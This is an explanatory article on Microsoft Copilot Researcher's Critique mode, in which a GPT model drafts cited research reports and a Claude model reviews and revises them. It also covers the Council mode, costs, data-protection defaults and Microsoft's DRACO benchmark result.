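# How Critique in Microsoft Copilot Researcher Has Claude Check GPT's Research Drafts

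## What Researcher is and what Critique added

Researcher is an AI agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft sells as an add-on to Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office software. Researcher answers a user's question by searching the web and the user's own files, emails and meetings, then writing a long report with citations. On 30 March 2026 Microsoft announced a mode called Critique, which splits the job between two language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). GPT, made by OpenAI, does the research and writes a draft. Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reviews and revises the draft before the user sees it.

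Researcher is a deep research agent, the usual name for an AI system that plans a research task, searches repeatedly and writes a cited report. It is slower than a chatbot by design. Microsoft advises customers to use Copilot Chat for quick answers and short summaries, and Researcher for questions that need many sources and end in a report they can share.

### From a work question to a cited report

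In *Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Gaurav Anand, a vice president for Microsoft 365 engineering, explained the process with an invented example. An employee asks how "Product P" performed in the fourth quarter compared with industry trends.

Researcher first plans by splitting the question into two subtasks, finding the company's own sales numbers and finding news or analyst reports on the industry. It may also ask the employee which region or competitor matters most. Then it works in rounds. In each round, it reasons about what is missing, retrieves it, and reviews what came back. In the first round, it pulls the fourth-quarter sales report and notes that one feature, F, helped drive the product's growth. Although nobody had asked about F, Researcher changes course in the second round to look for messages about F inside and outside the company and search the web for what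 competitors offer. It adds its findings to a running set of notes. When further rounds turn up only minor details, Researcher writes the report, which compares Product P with the market, cites the sales numbers and the outside analysis, and names F as what set the product apart.

Under the stopping rule Anand gave, the search ends at round m when ΔI<sub>m</sub> < ε, where ΔI<sub>m</sub> is the new insight from that round and ε is a small threshold. The rule tests for novelty, not accuracy, so ten sources that all repeat the same wrong market figure would satisfy it.

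In each round's review step, the model only judges whether the evidence it has just collected is relevant to the question, and keeps what is. It writes its answer last, and Anand described no later step in which it checks the finished sentences against their sources. He did credit Researcher's accuracy to its ability to double-check facts, and noted in support that it cited about ten sources per answer, but the number of citations doesn't measure their quality.

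Before Critique, a single model planned, researched, wrote and reviewed each report, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*. In March 2025 that model was OpenAI's deep research model, which OpenAI had built on a version of o3 and trained for research tasks.

Microsoft announced Researcher on 25 March 2025, with early access from April through its Frontier program for customers who want Copilot features still in development (Microsoft, 2025). The sample prompts were for ordinary office work, such as a report for a client's quarterly review that draws on every document, meeting and email about that client, plus any relevant outside news. Connectors could bring in data from other companies' software, such as Salesforce. By July, Ohio State University's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot agents available* (2025) listed policy analysis, grant proposals and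 syntheses of academic literature as good uses. It gave a limit of 25 queries a month, shared between Researcher and Analyst, a sister agent for data.

Much of what Researcher cites is private. In the early trials that Anand reported, 61.5% of answers cited at least one company document, 55.4% an email and 33.8% a meeting transcript, while 58.5% cited a web page. An outside reader cannot open many of these sources, so the person who requested the report, or a colleague with the same access, has to check them.

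### Errors, and the vocabulary for checking them

Suppose the draft on Product P gives sales growth of 12% and cites the fourth-quarter sales report, but the figure in that report is 9%. The 12% figure is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The sentence reads as smoothly as those around it and has a citation, but it lacks grounding, which means tying each claim in a report to a source that supports it. A true claim can also lack grounding. If the draft states without a source that feature F drove the growth, the claim may be correct, but the reader has no way to tell.

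Before Critique existed, *Microsoft Researcher Agent Can Speed Decision-Making, But Check Your Work* (Berry, 2025) warned customers that Researcher, like other AI services, was subject to hallucinations and that they needed to verify its analysis. Its error rate is harder to establish. The Express Tribune (2025) reported on an international study of 3,000 answers by AI assistants, including Copilot, to questions about the news, which found that 45% had at least one significant issue. That rate does not apply to Researcher, because the study did not test deep research reports on company data.

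Checking many reports takes two more tools, a rubric and an LLM judge. A rubric is a written list of criteria for checking or scoring a report. For Product P, it might require that the report state the correct sales figure, compare it with at least one outside source on the industry, and cite a document for each number. An LLM (large language model) judge is a model that scores or compares the output of other models, usually using a rubric. It is much cheaper than a panel of experts, but like the models it judges, it can be wrong.

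In 2025, Microsoft had human reviewers and LLM judges score answers to about 1,000 queries from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance and usefulness. Anand reported that Researcher beat ordinary Copilot Chat by 88.5% on accuracy and 70.4% on completeness, but he didn't publish the scores themselves. If the first figure is the rise in the average accuracy score, Copilot Chat averaged at most about 2.65, because a higher average would put Researcher above 5. That would make Copilot Chat a weak baseline. The comparison also doesn't show how many false statements remained in a typical Researcher report.

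Critique moves the rubric from testing into the product. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (Anand, 2026) describes a reviewing model that works through a set of criteria while the report is still unfinished and applies a "conservative grounding standard" to key claims. Unlike an LLM judge, which scores a finished report for a test, the reviewing model can change the text.

### How Claude came into Copilot

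Microsoft brought Anthropic's models into Copilot to improve its work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to an account by the technology publication The Information that Parekh (2026) summarised in *AI*. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in the two programs. Charles Lamanna, then a president at Microsoft, proposed to chief executive Satya Nadella that the company pay Anthropic for its models. Lamanna later said the idea was "heresy" at the time. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost under the two companies' partnership, and Microsoft's commercial chief objected to the price of Anthropic's. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at the mathematics in Excel and made better-looking slides.

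His second argument bears more closely on Critique. He said that building Copilot for too long on an assumption of "model monogamy" would make it too dependent on one model's behaviors. He was talking about how Microsoft engineers a product, but readers of research reports face much the same risk. If one model plans, searches, writes and checks, its habits affect every stage, and if it misreads something while searching, it may well misread it again while checking.

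Microsoft (2025) announced the change on 24 September, in a post by Lamanna. Customers in the Frontier program could opt in and choose between OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, once their administrator had allowed it. Microsoft also added Claude to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, but kept an OpenAI model as the default for new agents. ITPro's *Satya Nadella says ‘our multi-model approach goes beyond choice’* describes this as the latest step in Microsoft's shift away from exclusivity with OpenAI.

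Researcher's users, though, had to pick one model to do the whole job. Anyone who wanted a second opinion had to run the question again with the other model and compare two long reports by hand.

Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft extended Claude to all of Copilot Chat on 9 March 2026. Jared Spataro, who leads marketing for Microsoft's AI at Work division, said the company did not want to commit to one supplier because "every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill."

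### The announcement of 30 March 2026

Three weeks later, Microsoft began combining the two models as well as offering them as alternatives. It announced Critique in two posts on the same day. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* mainly covered another product, an agent for long office tasks built on Anthropic's technology, and described Critique briefly. Anand's post gave more detail and also introduced Council, a mode in which a GPT and a Claude model each write a full report for comparison. It reported a higher score on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 deep research tasks.

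Anand described one model that plans, searches and drafts and a second that acts as an expert reviewer, but he did not specify which model did which job. He presented the freedom to change which model fills each role as a strength of the design. Spataro did name the models, saying "GPT drafts, Claude reviews for accuracy, completeness, and citation integrity", as quoted in The Letter Two's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Cowork to Frontier Program, Upgrades Researcher With Multi-Model Intelligence* (2026). Microsoft's customer support page, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, describes the same division of labour. GeekWire reported that Microsoft said it expected the process to run in both directions eventually, with Claude drafting and GPT reviewing.

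Nicole Herskowitz, a corporate vice president for Microsoft 365 and Copilot, told Reuters in an interview carried by Allwork.Space that having the models work together would keep hallucinations in check, make the output more reliable and speed up users' work. A review that starts after the draft is finished adds a step, so any time saved has to come later, when the user checks and corrects the report. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), similarly gave the aim as more confident review of AI-generated research and less rework before a business decision. At launch, only customers in the Frontier program could use Critique, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's research assistant can now use multiple AI models simultaneously*.

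Microsoft had a commercial reason to care about reliability. In January 2026 it disclosed 15 million paid Copilot seats among its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers, about 3.3%. Foley (2026) notes that this count leaves out consumers and people who use Copilot Chat without the paid add-on. Beatrice Nolan, in an item for Alexei Oreskovic's Fortune newsletter *Microsoft revamps Copilot—with Anthropic* (2026), called Critique a direct attempt to address the errors that had slowed adoption by businesses, at a time of stiff competition from Google's Gemini and from Claude itself. Paid seats have since passed 30 million, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, but Microsoft has sold many other products under the Copilot name in that time, so the growth is not evidence that Critique works.

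Critique changed two things at once. It added a check after the draft, where Anand's 2025 account had none, and it gave that check to another company's model. Either change could improve a report, but the design alone doesn't show whether either does. GPT might catch the wrong sales figure for Product P if it went back to the sales report with a rubric, in which case using a second company's model adds little. Or Claude might catch the error because it doesn't share the tendency that led GPT to misread the page. Claude might also miss it, or introduce a new mistake while rewriting a correct paragraph. The employee who has to present the report sees only the finished version, and needs to know what Claude's check added and what evidence would show that.

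## How a report passes from GPT's draft to Claude's review

Steve Gustavson, Microsoft's corporate vice president for design and research, told GeekWire that the company deliberately separated drafting from reviewing in Critique because evaluation is "a different cognitive mode than generation." He said "you get the same blind spots twice" when one model does both.

Microsoft has explained GPT's drafting in much more detail than Claude's review. Most of that explanation dates from March 2025, a year before Critique. Anand's 2026 summary of the drafting stage has the same steps in the same order (plan, search repeatedly, write), so the older account probably still broadly applies, though Microsoft may have changed the details.

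### From the question to GPT's draft

The process starts with the user's prompt. In its guide to Researcher, Microsoft advises users to decide whether they want workplace data, web data or both, and to answer any clarifying questions, since this is their chance to steer the research. Researcher can read only the files, emails, meetings and chats that the user already has access to, and it searches the web with Bing. According to Microsoft's FAQ, an administrator can turn off web search but can't block or allow particular websites. The review therefore has to catch any unreliable site used in a draft.

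GPT then plans the research, using what it can find out about the user's company. Anand gave the example of an employee who asks to learn more about "Olympus". Researcher identifies Olympus as an internal AI project that the employee's team intends to rely on, and asks whether to focus on the underlying research or on integration. A misunderstanding here would affect every later step, and a reviewer that saw only a well-written report on the wrong aspect of Olympus would have little reason to object.

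Researcher starts with a broad, shallow search, running a query across many kinds of source at once and retrieving relevant passages from each document. The model then chooses which subjects to examine more closely, and can open a document, scroll through it and find words in it. Anand reported that questions about a company's own affairs took 30–50% more rounds of searching than questions about the public web to reach the same coverage. Researcher can also pass a subtask to another agent, such as one that forecasts sales. A forecast is harder to check than a quotation because it is calculated, and there may be no line in a document to compare it with.

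GPT writes the draft from its running notes, so it can get a number wrong either when it takes the note from the source or when it turns the note into a sentence. Researcher also cannot process images in the documents it receives, so a number that appears only in an image of a chart never gets into the notes.

The finished draft then goes to Claude, but Microsoft has not specified what goes with it. Claude might receive only the draft and the user's request, or it might also get GPT's plan, notes and retrieved passages. Without the passages, Claude could do little more than judge whether a figure looks plausible, because it couldn't compare the figure with its source.

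### What Claude does with the draft

In Critique, Claude starts from GPT's answer, whereas in Council each model answers the question separately. Press coverage has sometimes been unclear about this difference. The Standard's *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades rolls out Copilot Cowork to early access customers* described Critique as pulling outputs from both models for every response, which could suggest that each model writes its own answer.

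Anand wrote that the reviewer examines the report from several angles and then "generates an enhanced report". He compared this to review in academic and professional research. However, an academic reviewer normally sends comments to the author, who decides what to change and can argue back. In Anand's description, the reviewer writes the new version itself, which makes Claude more like an editor with authority over the final text.

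The review follows a rubric, of which Microsoft has published three headings, each with a sentence of explanation.

When assessing source reliability, the reviewer favours sources that are reputable, authoritative and appropriate to the field, and evidence that a reader could verify. On the open web, for example, a national statistics office should count for more than a vendor's blog. The standard is less clear for a company's own material, such as an email from the head of sales or a spreadsheet that may not be the final version, because these have no public reputation. Such sources are common in Researcher's work, since more than half of the answers in Microsoft's 2025 trial cited an email, but Microsoft has not explained how Claude ranks them.

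Completeness means that the report satisfies the intent of the user's request, with "relevant and unique insights". Claude must therefore receive the request in some form, because it can't judge from the draft alone whether the report answers the question. Two careful readers would usually agree on whether a report answers every part of a question, but the uniqueness of its insights is a matter of taste.

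The third heading, "strict evidence grounding enforcement", requires every key claim to have a precise citation to a reliable source. Anand called the standard conservative, which presumably means that a claim with doubtful support should be weakened or removed. It applies only to key claims, which he did not define. It also tests whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. If an analyst's report gives the wrong size for a market, a sentence that repeats the number and cites the report still counts as grounded.

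The last two headings can conflict, because a reviewer looking for gaps will want to add material that a reviewer enforcing citations would want to remove. Without the full rubric, readers can't tell which heading takes priority when a sub-question has only a poor source.

### An editor and not a second author

Anand said the review should strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". He did not give a reason, but a good one is that Microsoft has described no step after Claude's review. Two models have worked on any sentence of GPT's that Claude keeps or corrects, but new claims that Claude adds reach the user without a second model checking them, as every claim did before Critique.

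The limit is hard to reconcile with Anand's statement in the same post that Critique pushes Researcher to identify missing angles and "close coverage gaps". To close a gap, one of the models has to write new sentences, and those need evidence. The evidence could come from material GPT had already collected, from a new search, or from Claude's training, which would leave the new sentences without a source.

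Anand's explanation for the improved citations points to the first of these. He attributed the gain mainly to better use of existing sources, because the review emphasizes selecting and citing evidence "rather than increasing source coverage". If so, Claude mostly rearranges and tightens what GPT found, as an editor would, and can do little about a document GPT never retrieved.

The cost of Critique also suggests that Claude's review is a much smaller job than GPT's research. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reported that Critique costs about 20% more than using a single model, and Council about 2.5 times as much. If a report from GPT alone costs 100 units, Critique's review adds about 20, while Council's separate Claude report and comparison together add about 150. Claude evidently could not repeat GPT's whole investigation for 20 units, although that might well be enough to open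 a few of the cited sources. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it suggests that Anand was not describing how Microsoft divides the computing budget when he wrote of giving evaluation "as much emphasis" as generation.

### Whether Claude checks facts, edits text or both

Microsoft has described the review in at least six places, and the descriptions differ slightly. In a post, Anand describes the second model as "validating claims" and improving the presentation and structure. Spataro's launch summary put accuracy first, and the product roadmap entry, Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026), uses nearly the same words.

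Microsoft's support page for Critique tells customers that Claude gives the report a "second reasoning pass" to strengthen its structure and completeness. It also says that Critique prioritizes reputable sources and ensures that key statements have clear citations, but it does not use the word "accuracy". Microsoft's notice to administrators also promised better structure, completeness and citation quality. In *Claude + GPT*, a video for IT staff, Microsoft said that one model generates the research output and another refines it. The video's notes mention a "dedicated review model" that applies source reliability and evidence grounding.

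| Description | What Claude checks | What Claude edits |
|---|---|---|
| Anand, launch post | Claims, sources, completeness, citations | Presentation and structure; writes the revised report |
| Microsoft, roadmap entry | Accuracy, completeness, citation integrity | No mention |
| Microsoft, support page | Sources, and citations for key statements | Structure and completeness |
| Microsoft, administrators' notice | Sources, and citations for key statements | Structure, completeness and citation quality |
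| Microsoft, video | No mention | "Refines" the output |

These descriptions suggest that Claude both checks and edits the report, but they are much clearer about the editing. Almost every version has Claude improving the report, and Anand stated outright that the reviewer generates a new one. "Validating claims" is vaguer and could mean at least three things. Claude could confirm that each important sentence has a citation, open the cited page to confirm that it supports the sentence, or look for independent evidence that the sentence is true. The first check takes seconds and would miss most wrong figures, while the last is close to doing the research again. Nothing Microsoft has published shows which one Claude performs.

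Gustavson combined the two roles when he told GeekWire that Claude had proved to be "a fantastic synthesizer and sort of check" on GPT's work. Synthesis is a writing skill, and a model can be very good at it without being good at noticing a wrong number in a report.

Anand also described the second model as "acting as an expert reviewer". This describes its role, but he did not claim that Microsoft had given it special training or that medical and legal reports go to different reviewers. The stages he set out run in one direction, from draft to review to final report, and GeekWire described the models as working in sequence. His phrase "second reasoning pass" fits these stages better than "powerful feedback loop", which he also used. In a feedback loop, the reviewer's objections would normally go back to the drafting model, which would search again and submit a new draft.

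### An invented market report

The company, sources and figures in this example are invented. A manager at a firm that makes office coffee machines asks Researcher how large the German market was in 2025, how fast it grew, and whether customers rent or buy their machines.

GPT's draft puts the market at €400 million, citing a coffee machine retailer's blog, and growth at 8%, citing a trade association's annual report. It does not mention renting. The blog gives no source for its figure. The 8% in the association's report covers all coffee machines, including those sold to households. A table further down in the report gives growth of 3% and a market of €340 million for office machines alone.

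The source reliability check should flag the blog. Claude can see from the citation alone that it is a weak source for a national total, because a retailer has an interest in making the market look big. If Claude has the text of the association's report, it can replace €400 million with €340 million and change the citation, but if it has only the draft, it can attribute the number to the retailer or remove it.

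To check completeness, Claude compares the draft with the request and finds that the question about renting has no answer. This problem, too, is easier to notice than to fix. Suppose the association's report also states that 60% of new office machines went out on rental contracts, and GPT copied this into its notes but left it out of the draft. If Claude has the notes, it can add a sentence with a citation and remain an editor. If there is no such evidence, the safe revision is to tell the manager that the sources did not contain an answer. Adding a paragraph from general knowledge about why companies like to rent would make the report look complete, but it would break the grounding standard and make Claude a second author.

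The growth figure is the hardest of the three to catch. The sentence gives a precise number and cites a respectable source, so it looks well grounded. Even searching the association's report for "8%" would find a match. Claude has to read the surrounding passage to find out that the number covers household machines too.

If Claude can read the report, the manager receives something like this:

German companies spent €340 million on office coffee machines in 2025, 3% more than the year before. About 60% of new machines were rented.

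This is a much better answer, though it now rests entirely on one trade association. If Claude can't read the report, the result might be:

> One retailer estimates the German market for office coffee machines at €400 million. The market grew by 8% in 2025. The available sources do not show whether customers prefer to rent or buy.

The second version has been through the same three checks. It states the market's size more cautiously than the draft and notes the missing answer, but it still contains the wrong growth rate. A manager who used this version to project the market one year ahead would get €432 million, whereas the association's figures would give about €350 million.

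### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has not published the design details that determine which of those two versions a real user would get. It revised its notice to administrators in April 2026 and its roadmap entry in August, but neither revision supplied those details. The roadmap entry still listed Critique as in development, with general availability planned for December 2026, and described the review in a single sentence.

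Microsoft does not specify the exact model versions, and its support pages refer only to GPT and Claude. The Claude versions it named in September 2025, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, predate Critique. Anand's launch post mentions two model versions but does not identify either as part of Critique. GPT-5.2 was the LLM judge that scored the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 powered a competing product from Perplexity.

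More recent model names come from unofficial sources. Quickenden (2026), in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, reported on his technology blog that Microsoft was adding Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat, Cowork and Copilot Studio. Researcher was not on that list, so saying that Critique runs on either model would be a guess. Gustavson asked of users, "Do they need to know it's 5.2 versus whatever?" and answered, "I don't think so." Someone who only wants a good report may agree, but a company that tests Critique one month and relies on it the next cannot know whether it is still using the models it tested.

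Microsoft has published only the rubric's three headings, not the full rubric or the review prompt. It is unclear whether Claude applies the same criteria to every report or the system writes new ones for each question. Customers can't supply their own criteria because Microsoft does not let them modify Researcher's predefined logic. A law firm that accepts only court records as evidence can ask for that in its prompt, but can't make it a rule of the review.

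Microsoft has not said whether Claude can search or open sources when it reviews a draft, and this omission matters most for accuracy. Microsoft's support page describes a separate option in which Claude researches and writes a whole report, so the company has already connected Claude to Researcher's search tools. Letting Claude use them as a reviewer would presumably be simple. However, Anand mentioned retrieval only when he described the generating model, and the review costs too little to include more than a limited amount of retrieval.

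The number of rounds is also unknown. The phrase "second reasoning pass" suggests one round, while "feedback loop" suggests more. Running time doesn't reveal the number either, because Microsoft's estimate that Researcher takes 10 to 45 minutes on highly complex questions doesn't separate drafting from review.

If the models disagree, Claude's version seems to stand, since Claude writes the final version and Microsoft has described no step in which GPT can reply. Users would presumably want this most of the time, but if Claude misreads a source, it can replace a correct sentence with a wrong one. Gustavson told GeekWire that Microsoft was evaluating setups with "an LLM judge in between the two", which might settle such disputes, but he did not present this as part of Critique.

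Microsoft's instructions for Critique also don't mention any way to see what Claude changed, such as GPT's original draft, a marked-up copy or a list of removed claims. Council, by contrast, keeps both models' reports and points out where they differ. In Critique, GPT and Claude could disagree over a sales figure without the delivered report showing that the figure was in doubt. The user's administrator can't look it up afterwards, because by default Microsoft doesn't give administrators access to the content of Researcher sessions. The user could run the same question through GPT alone, but GPT would search again and might find different sources, so the differences between the two reports would not show what Claude had changed.

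## Choosing between Critique, a single model and Council

Users can choose Council instead of Critique to see where GPT and Claude disagree, or choose GPT alone to avoid using Claude. The options that appear in Researcher depend first on the user's employer.

### What must be in place before Critique runs

Critique needs a paid Copilot licence, membership of the Frontier program and an administrator's permission to use Anthropic's models. Users can choose models only in the desktop and web versions of the Copilot app. Hale (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365 subscription*, that businesses no longer need a Microsoft 365 subscription to buy the licence.

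The Anthropic permission also controls Council. In its notice to administrators, Microsoft said that Critique and Council have no switches of their own and both turn on once Anthropic and report generation with Claude are enabled. A company therefore can't allow Claude's review while blocking reports that Claude writes by itself. It can limit who gets Claude, because in late April 2026 Microsoft began letting administrators assign Anthropic's models to specific users or groups.

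Researcher's model picker is set to Auto by default, which runs Critique. The other options are GPT, Claude and Model Council. Before Critique was introduced, choosing Claude applied only to the current session, after which Researcher returned to the default model. Users who rely on a particular option may want to check the picker each time.

According to Microsoft's instructions, Auto in Researcher uses Critique's fixed sequence. Elsewhere in Copilot, Auto picks models and effort for each task to balance quality, speed and cost, as Spataro (2026) described it in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*.

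If an administrator turns Anthropic off, Critique can't run. Since 1 May 2026, Microsoft has withheld Anthropic's models "and related features" from any organisation that has not enabled Anthropic under the current terms. Researcher evidently works without Claude, since Microsoft (2026) has launched it in GCC, a version of Microsoft 365 for US government customers, where Anthropic's models are not available. Microsoft's instructions do not explain what Auto does when Anthropic is off, but GPT most likely writes the report and no second model reviews it.

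Two colleagues at the same company who both leave Researcher on Auto could also have their queries handled differently if only one of them belongs to a group with access to Claude. According to Microsoft, Copilot shows an indicator when Claude is in use, so the person who runs the query can check, but a manager who receives the report by email would have to ask.

### How Council works

Council sends the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time. Each researches the question and writes a complete report with its own citations. A third model, which Anand calls the judge, then compares the reports and writes a short summary that Microsoft calls a "cover letter". The summary describes where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. The reports may differ in the size of a number, how they frame the question or how they interpret the evidence.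 The user receives the summary and both full reports.

In the invented coffee machine example, suppose GPT reports growth of 8%, while Claude reads further down the same trade association report and gives 3%. Council's cover letter should point out the difference, which Critique would not do, and the manager can check the association's report in a few minutes to see which figure is right. But if both models stop at the first number, both reports give 8% and the cover letter presents it as a point of agreement.

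Office Watch argued that a finding is more convincing when both models reach it independently. The argument is strongest when the two reports cite different sources. If both cite the same page, their agreement gives some protection against a misreading of the page but none against an error in it.

The cover letter is also new text, written by a judge model that Microsoft has not named. No other model reviews the letter, and Microsoft has not said that the judge opens the sources the reports cite. A reader in a hurry may read only the cover letter, so its main points are worth checking against the two reports.

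### What each choice suits

| | GPT or Claude alone | Critique | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| User receives | One report | One report, drafted by GPT and revised by Claude | Two reports and a summary |
| Approximate cost, with one model as 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| User waits for | One model's research and writing | GPT's draft, then Claude's review | The slower of two reports, then the comparison |
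| Disagreement between models | None to show | Not shown | Set out in the summary |

Critique is a sensible default for a report that someone will act on or pass to colleagues. It produces one document and uses only a little more computing than a single model. Microsoft reported a higher benchmark score for Critique than for Researcher with one model, but published no score for Council, so the case for Council rests on its design.

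GPT alone suits a company that doesn't want its material to reach Anthropic. Claude alone is worth trying when GPT keeps missing useful sources, because in Critique GPT still does the searching. But no second model then reviews Claude's report.

Council makes most sense when a wrong answer would be expensive and the user has time to resolve disagreements, such as when a company is deciding whether to enter a new market. It is a poor choice for a routine briefing because the user would have two long reports to read when one would be enough.

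### Waiting time, usage limits and cost

Microsoft has not published separate waiting times for the modes, only its general estimate of 10 to 45 minutes for highly complex questions. The order of the steps does show where the extra time comes from. In Critique, Claude can't review a draft until GPT has finished it, so the two times add up. In Council, the two models work in parallel:

Critique time = GPT's draft + Claude's review

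Council time = the longer of GPT's report and Claude's report + the judge's comparison

Suppose GPT needs 20 minutes to research and write, Claude needs 22, a review takes 4 and a comparison takes 3. GPT alone would take 20 minutes, Critique 24 and Council 25. Council would take only a minute longer than Critique because GPT and Claude work in parallel. But running them in parallel doesn't reduce the computing power they use, and based on the figures Axios reported, Council costs about twice as much to run as Critique.

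Users don't currently pay for each of those extra calls. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*, noted that the Copilot licence includes Claude at no additional cost, but he expected the expense of a second supplier and of Researcher's two-model modes to push Microsoft towards charging partly by usage. A reader of Anand's launch post, concerned mainly about the environment, asked how the new modes would affect token counts (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use), but Microsoft has not published a figure.

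Usage limits are also unclear. Ohio State's figure of 25 queries a month dates from July 2025. Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) describes the current limits on Copilot's premium models as vague. Microsoft expects the vast majority of users never to reach them, and warns those who come close so they can switch to Auto or another model. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) says that from mid-December, organisations will be able to use Copilot Credits to keep models running past the limits. Neither source covers Researcher specifically, and Microsoft has not specified whether a Council run counts as one query or two.

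### Where the data goes

When Claude reviews a report, company data goes to Anthropic. Even if Claude receives only GPT's draft, that draft may quote emails, sales figures and meeting notes. The OpenAI models in Copilot run in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Berry reported in June 2026 that data sent to Claude leaves Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States.

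The contract terms have improved considerably since Claude first came to Researcher. In September 2025, Microsoft offered Claude under Anthropic's terms of service. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) quotes Microsoft's warning at the time that its data protection agreement, data residency commitments, audit requirements and copyright commitment did not apply. The article also criticises the lack of audit detail when Researcher used Claude.

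In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, an outside company that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contracts and oversight. Microsoft now applies its own product terms, data protection agreement and copyright commitment to Claude in Copilot. Lamanna (2026) wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that customer data is not used to train generative AI foundation models.

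These terms do not fully cover some of Anthropic's most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic keeps data from these models, mostly for up to 30 days (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) quotes Microsoft documentation stating that the Microsoft customer agreement does not cover the stored data. These models stay off everywhere unless an administrator opts in separately.

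The other Claude models have been on by default for most commercial customers since January 2026, but off by default in the UK, the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), such as Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft will change this on 9 December 2026.

| Customer's location | Default before 9 December 2026 | Default from 9 December 2026 | Where Claude handles the data |
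|---|---|---|---|
| Most commercial customers elsewhere | On | On | Mostly in the United States |
| EU and EFTA | Off | On | Moving into the EU and EFTA during December |
| UK | Off | On | United States |
| US government clouds | Not available | Not available | Not applicable |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. On 5 November, Lamanna announced that Claude would be included in it by the end of the year and described the setting as off by default. By 14 November, Topedia Blog had told administrators that Microsoft would switch the setting on unless they acted first. The boundary does not cover the UK, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has not announced an equivalent commitment for processing data there.

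Administrators who have already chosen all users, no users or specific groups will keep their setting. If they have made no choice, Microsoft will turn Claude on for everyone. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), it will do the same for organisations that allowed Claude only in Microsoft 365 apps such as Word and Excel, because it is retiring that option. Unless these organisations act, Claude will become available in tools such as Researcher, where they had deliberately excluded it.

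Berry advised companies to disable Anthropic until their questions about data protection were answered. The move into the EU Data Boundary resolves much of his concern about data location for European customers, but not for British ones. Disabling Anthropic also means losing Critique, so an organisation has to weigh possibly better reports against sending their contents to another company.

### Availability in December 2026

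At the start of December 2026, Critique was still officially a preview for Frontier customers. Microsoft (2026) first planned general availability for July on its product roadmap, then changed the month to December on 4 August. The entry still had the status "In development" in late November. Microsoft also updated Council's entry on 4 August and listed it as in development.

Microsoft's autumn announcements were mostly about other products. Its October round-up of new Copilot features (Microsoft, 2026) had no heading for Researcher. The release notes of 4 November opened with changes to Excel and administrator tools. At the Ignite conference on 17 November, Spataro opened with a list of products that had become generally available, which included Copilot's new Home screen and an app-hosting service but not Critique.

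The roadmap gives a month but no day, so Microsoft could still meet the December date. Official availability also doesn't always match what a particular user sees. Around launch, Office Watch found Council on a test account with an ordinary Business plan, even though Microsoft had limited it to Frontier. If Critique reaches general availability this month, it will arrive at about the same time as the new European default, and Claude could end up reviewing reports for many people who never chose it.

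Copilot's list of models has changed much faster. Office Watch reported on 3 October that Microsoft was adding Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to the Office apps and other parts of Copilot, where it had added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in September. Frontier customers can also choose Grok, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), in the Office apps, according to buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026).

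Microsoft has not named the exact models Researcher uses. Berry reported in June that both Critique and Council use Anthropic's Opus models, but he did not specify which version.

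## How Microsoft measured Critique and what the score shows

Microsoft's main public evidence for Critique is a score of 57.4 out of 100 on DRACO, a benchmark that the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2026. The best system in Perplexity's own tests, a Perplexity product, scored 50.4 with the same LLM judge. Microsoft presented the difference as a 13.8% improvement. This figure compares Researcher using Critique with Perplexity's product, not with Researcher without Critique, though news reports often took it to mean that Claude's review had made Researcher 13.8% better.

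### Where DRACO's tasks come from

DRACO stands for Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness, and Objectivity. Its 100 tasks all began as requests that people typed into Perplexity's Deep Research agent. For *DRACO*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 difficult requests in English from September and October 2025. They counted a request as difficult if the user had given an answer a thumbs-down or had reacted badly to it.

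A language model removed personal details from the requests and then expanded each request. One began as a few phrases about the industrial automation market, robots and government initiatives. The finished task requires an analysis of Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025 in four numbered parts, names two companies whose contracts the report should cover, and lists the official sources to prefer. The team then removed requests for which experts would disagree about what makes a good answer.

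The final 100 tasks are split among ten domains in roughly the same proportions as people's use of Perplexity's agent. The domains are finance, shopping, academic research, technology, general knowledge, user-experience design, law, medicine, personal assistance and "needle in a haystack", where the task is to find something obscure. One such task is to find out who designed the treehouses for a 2008 exhibition at Longwood Gardens and provide a source from that time about the design.

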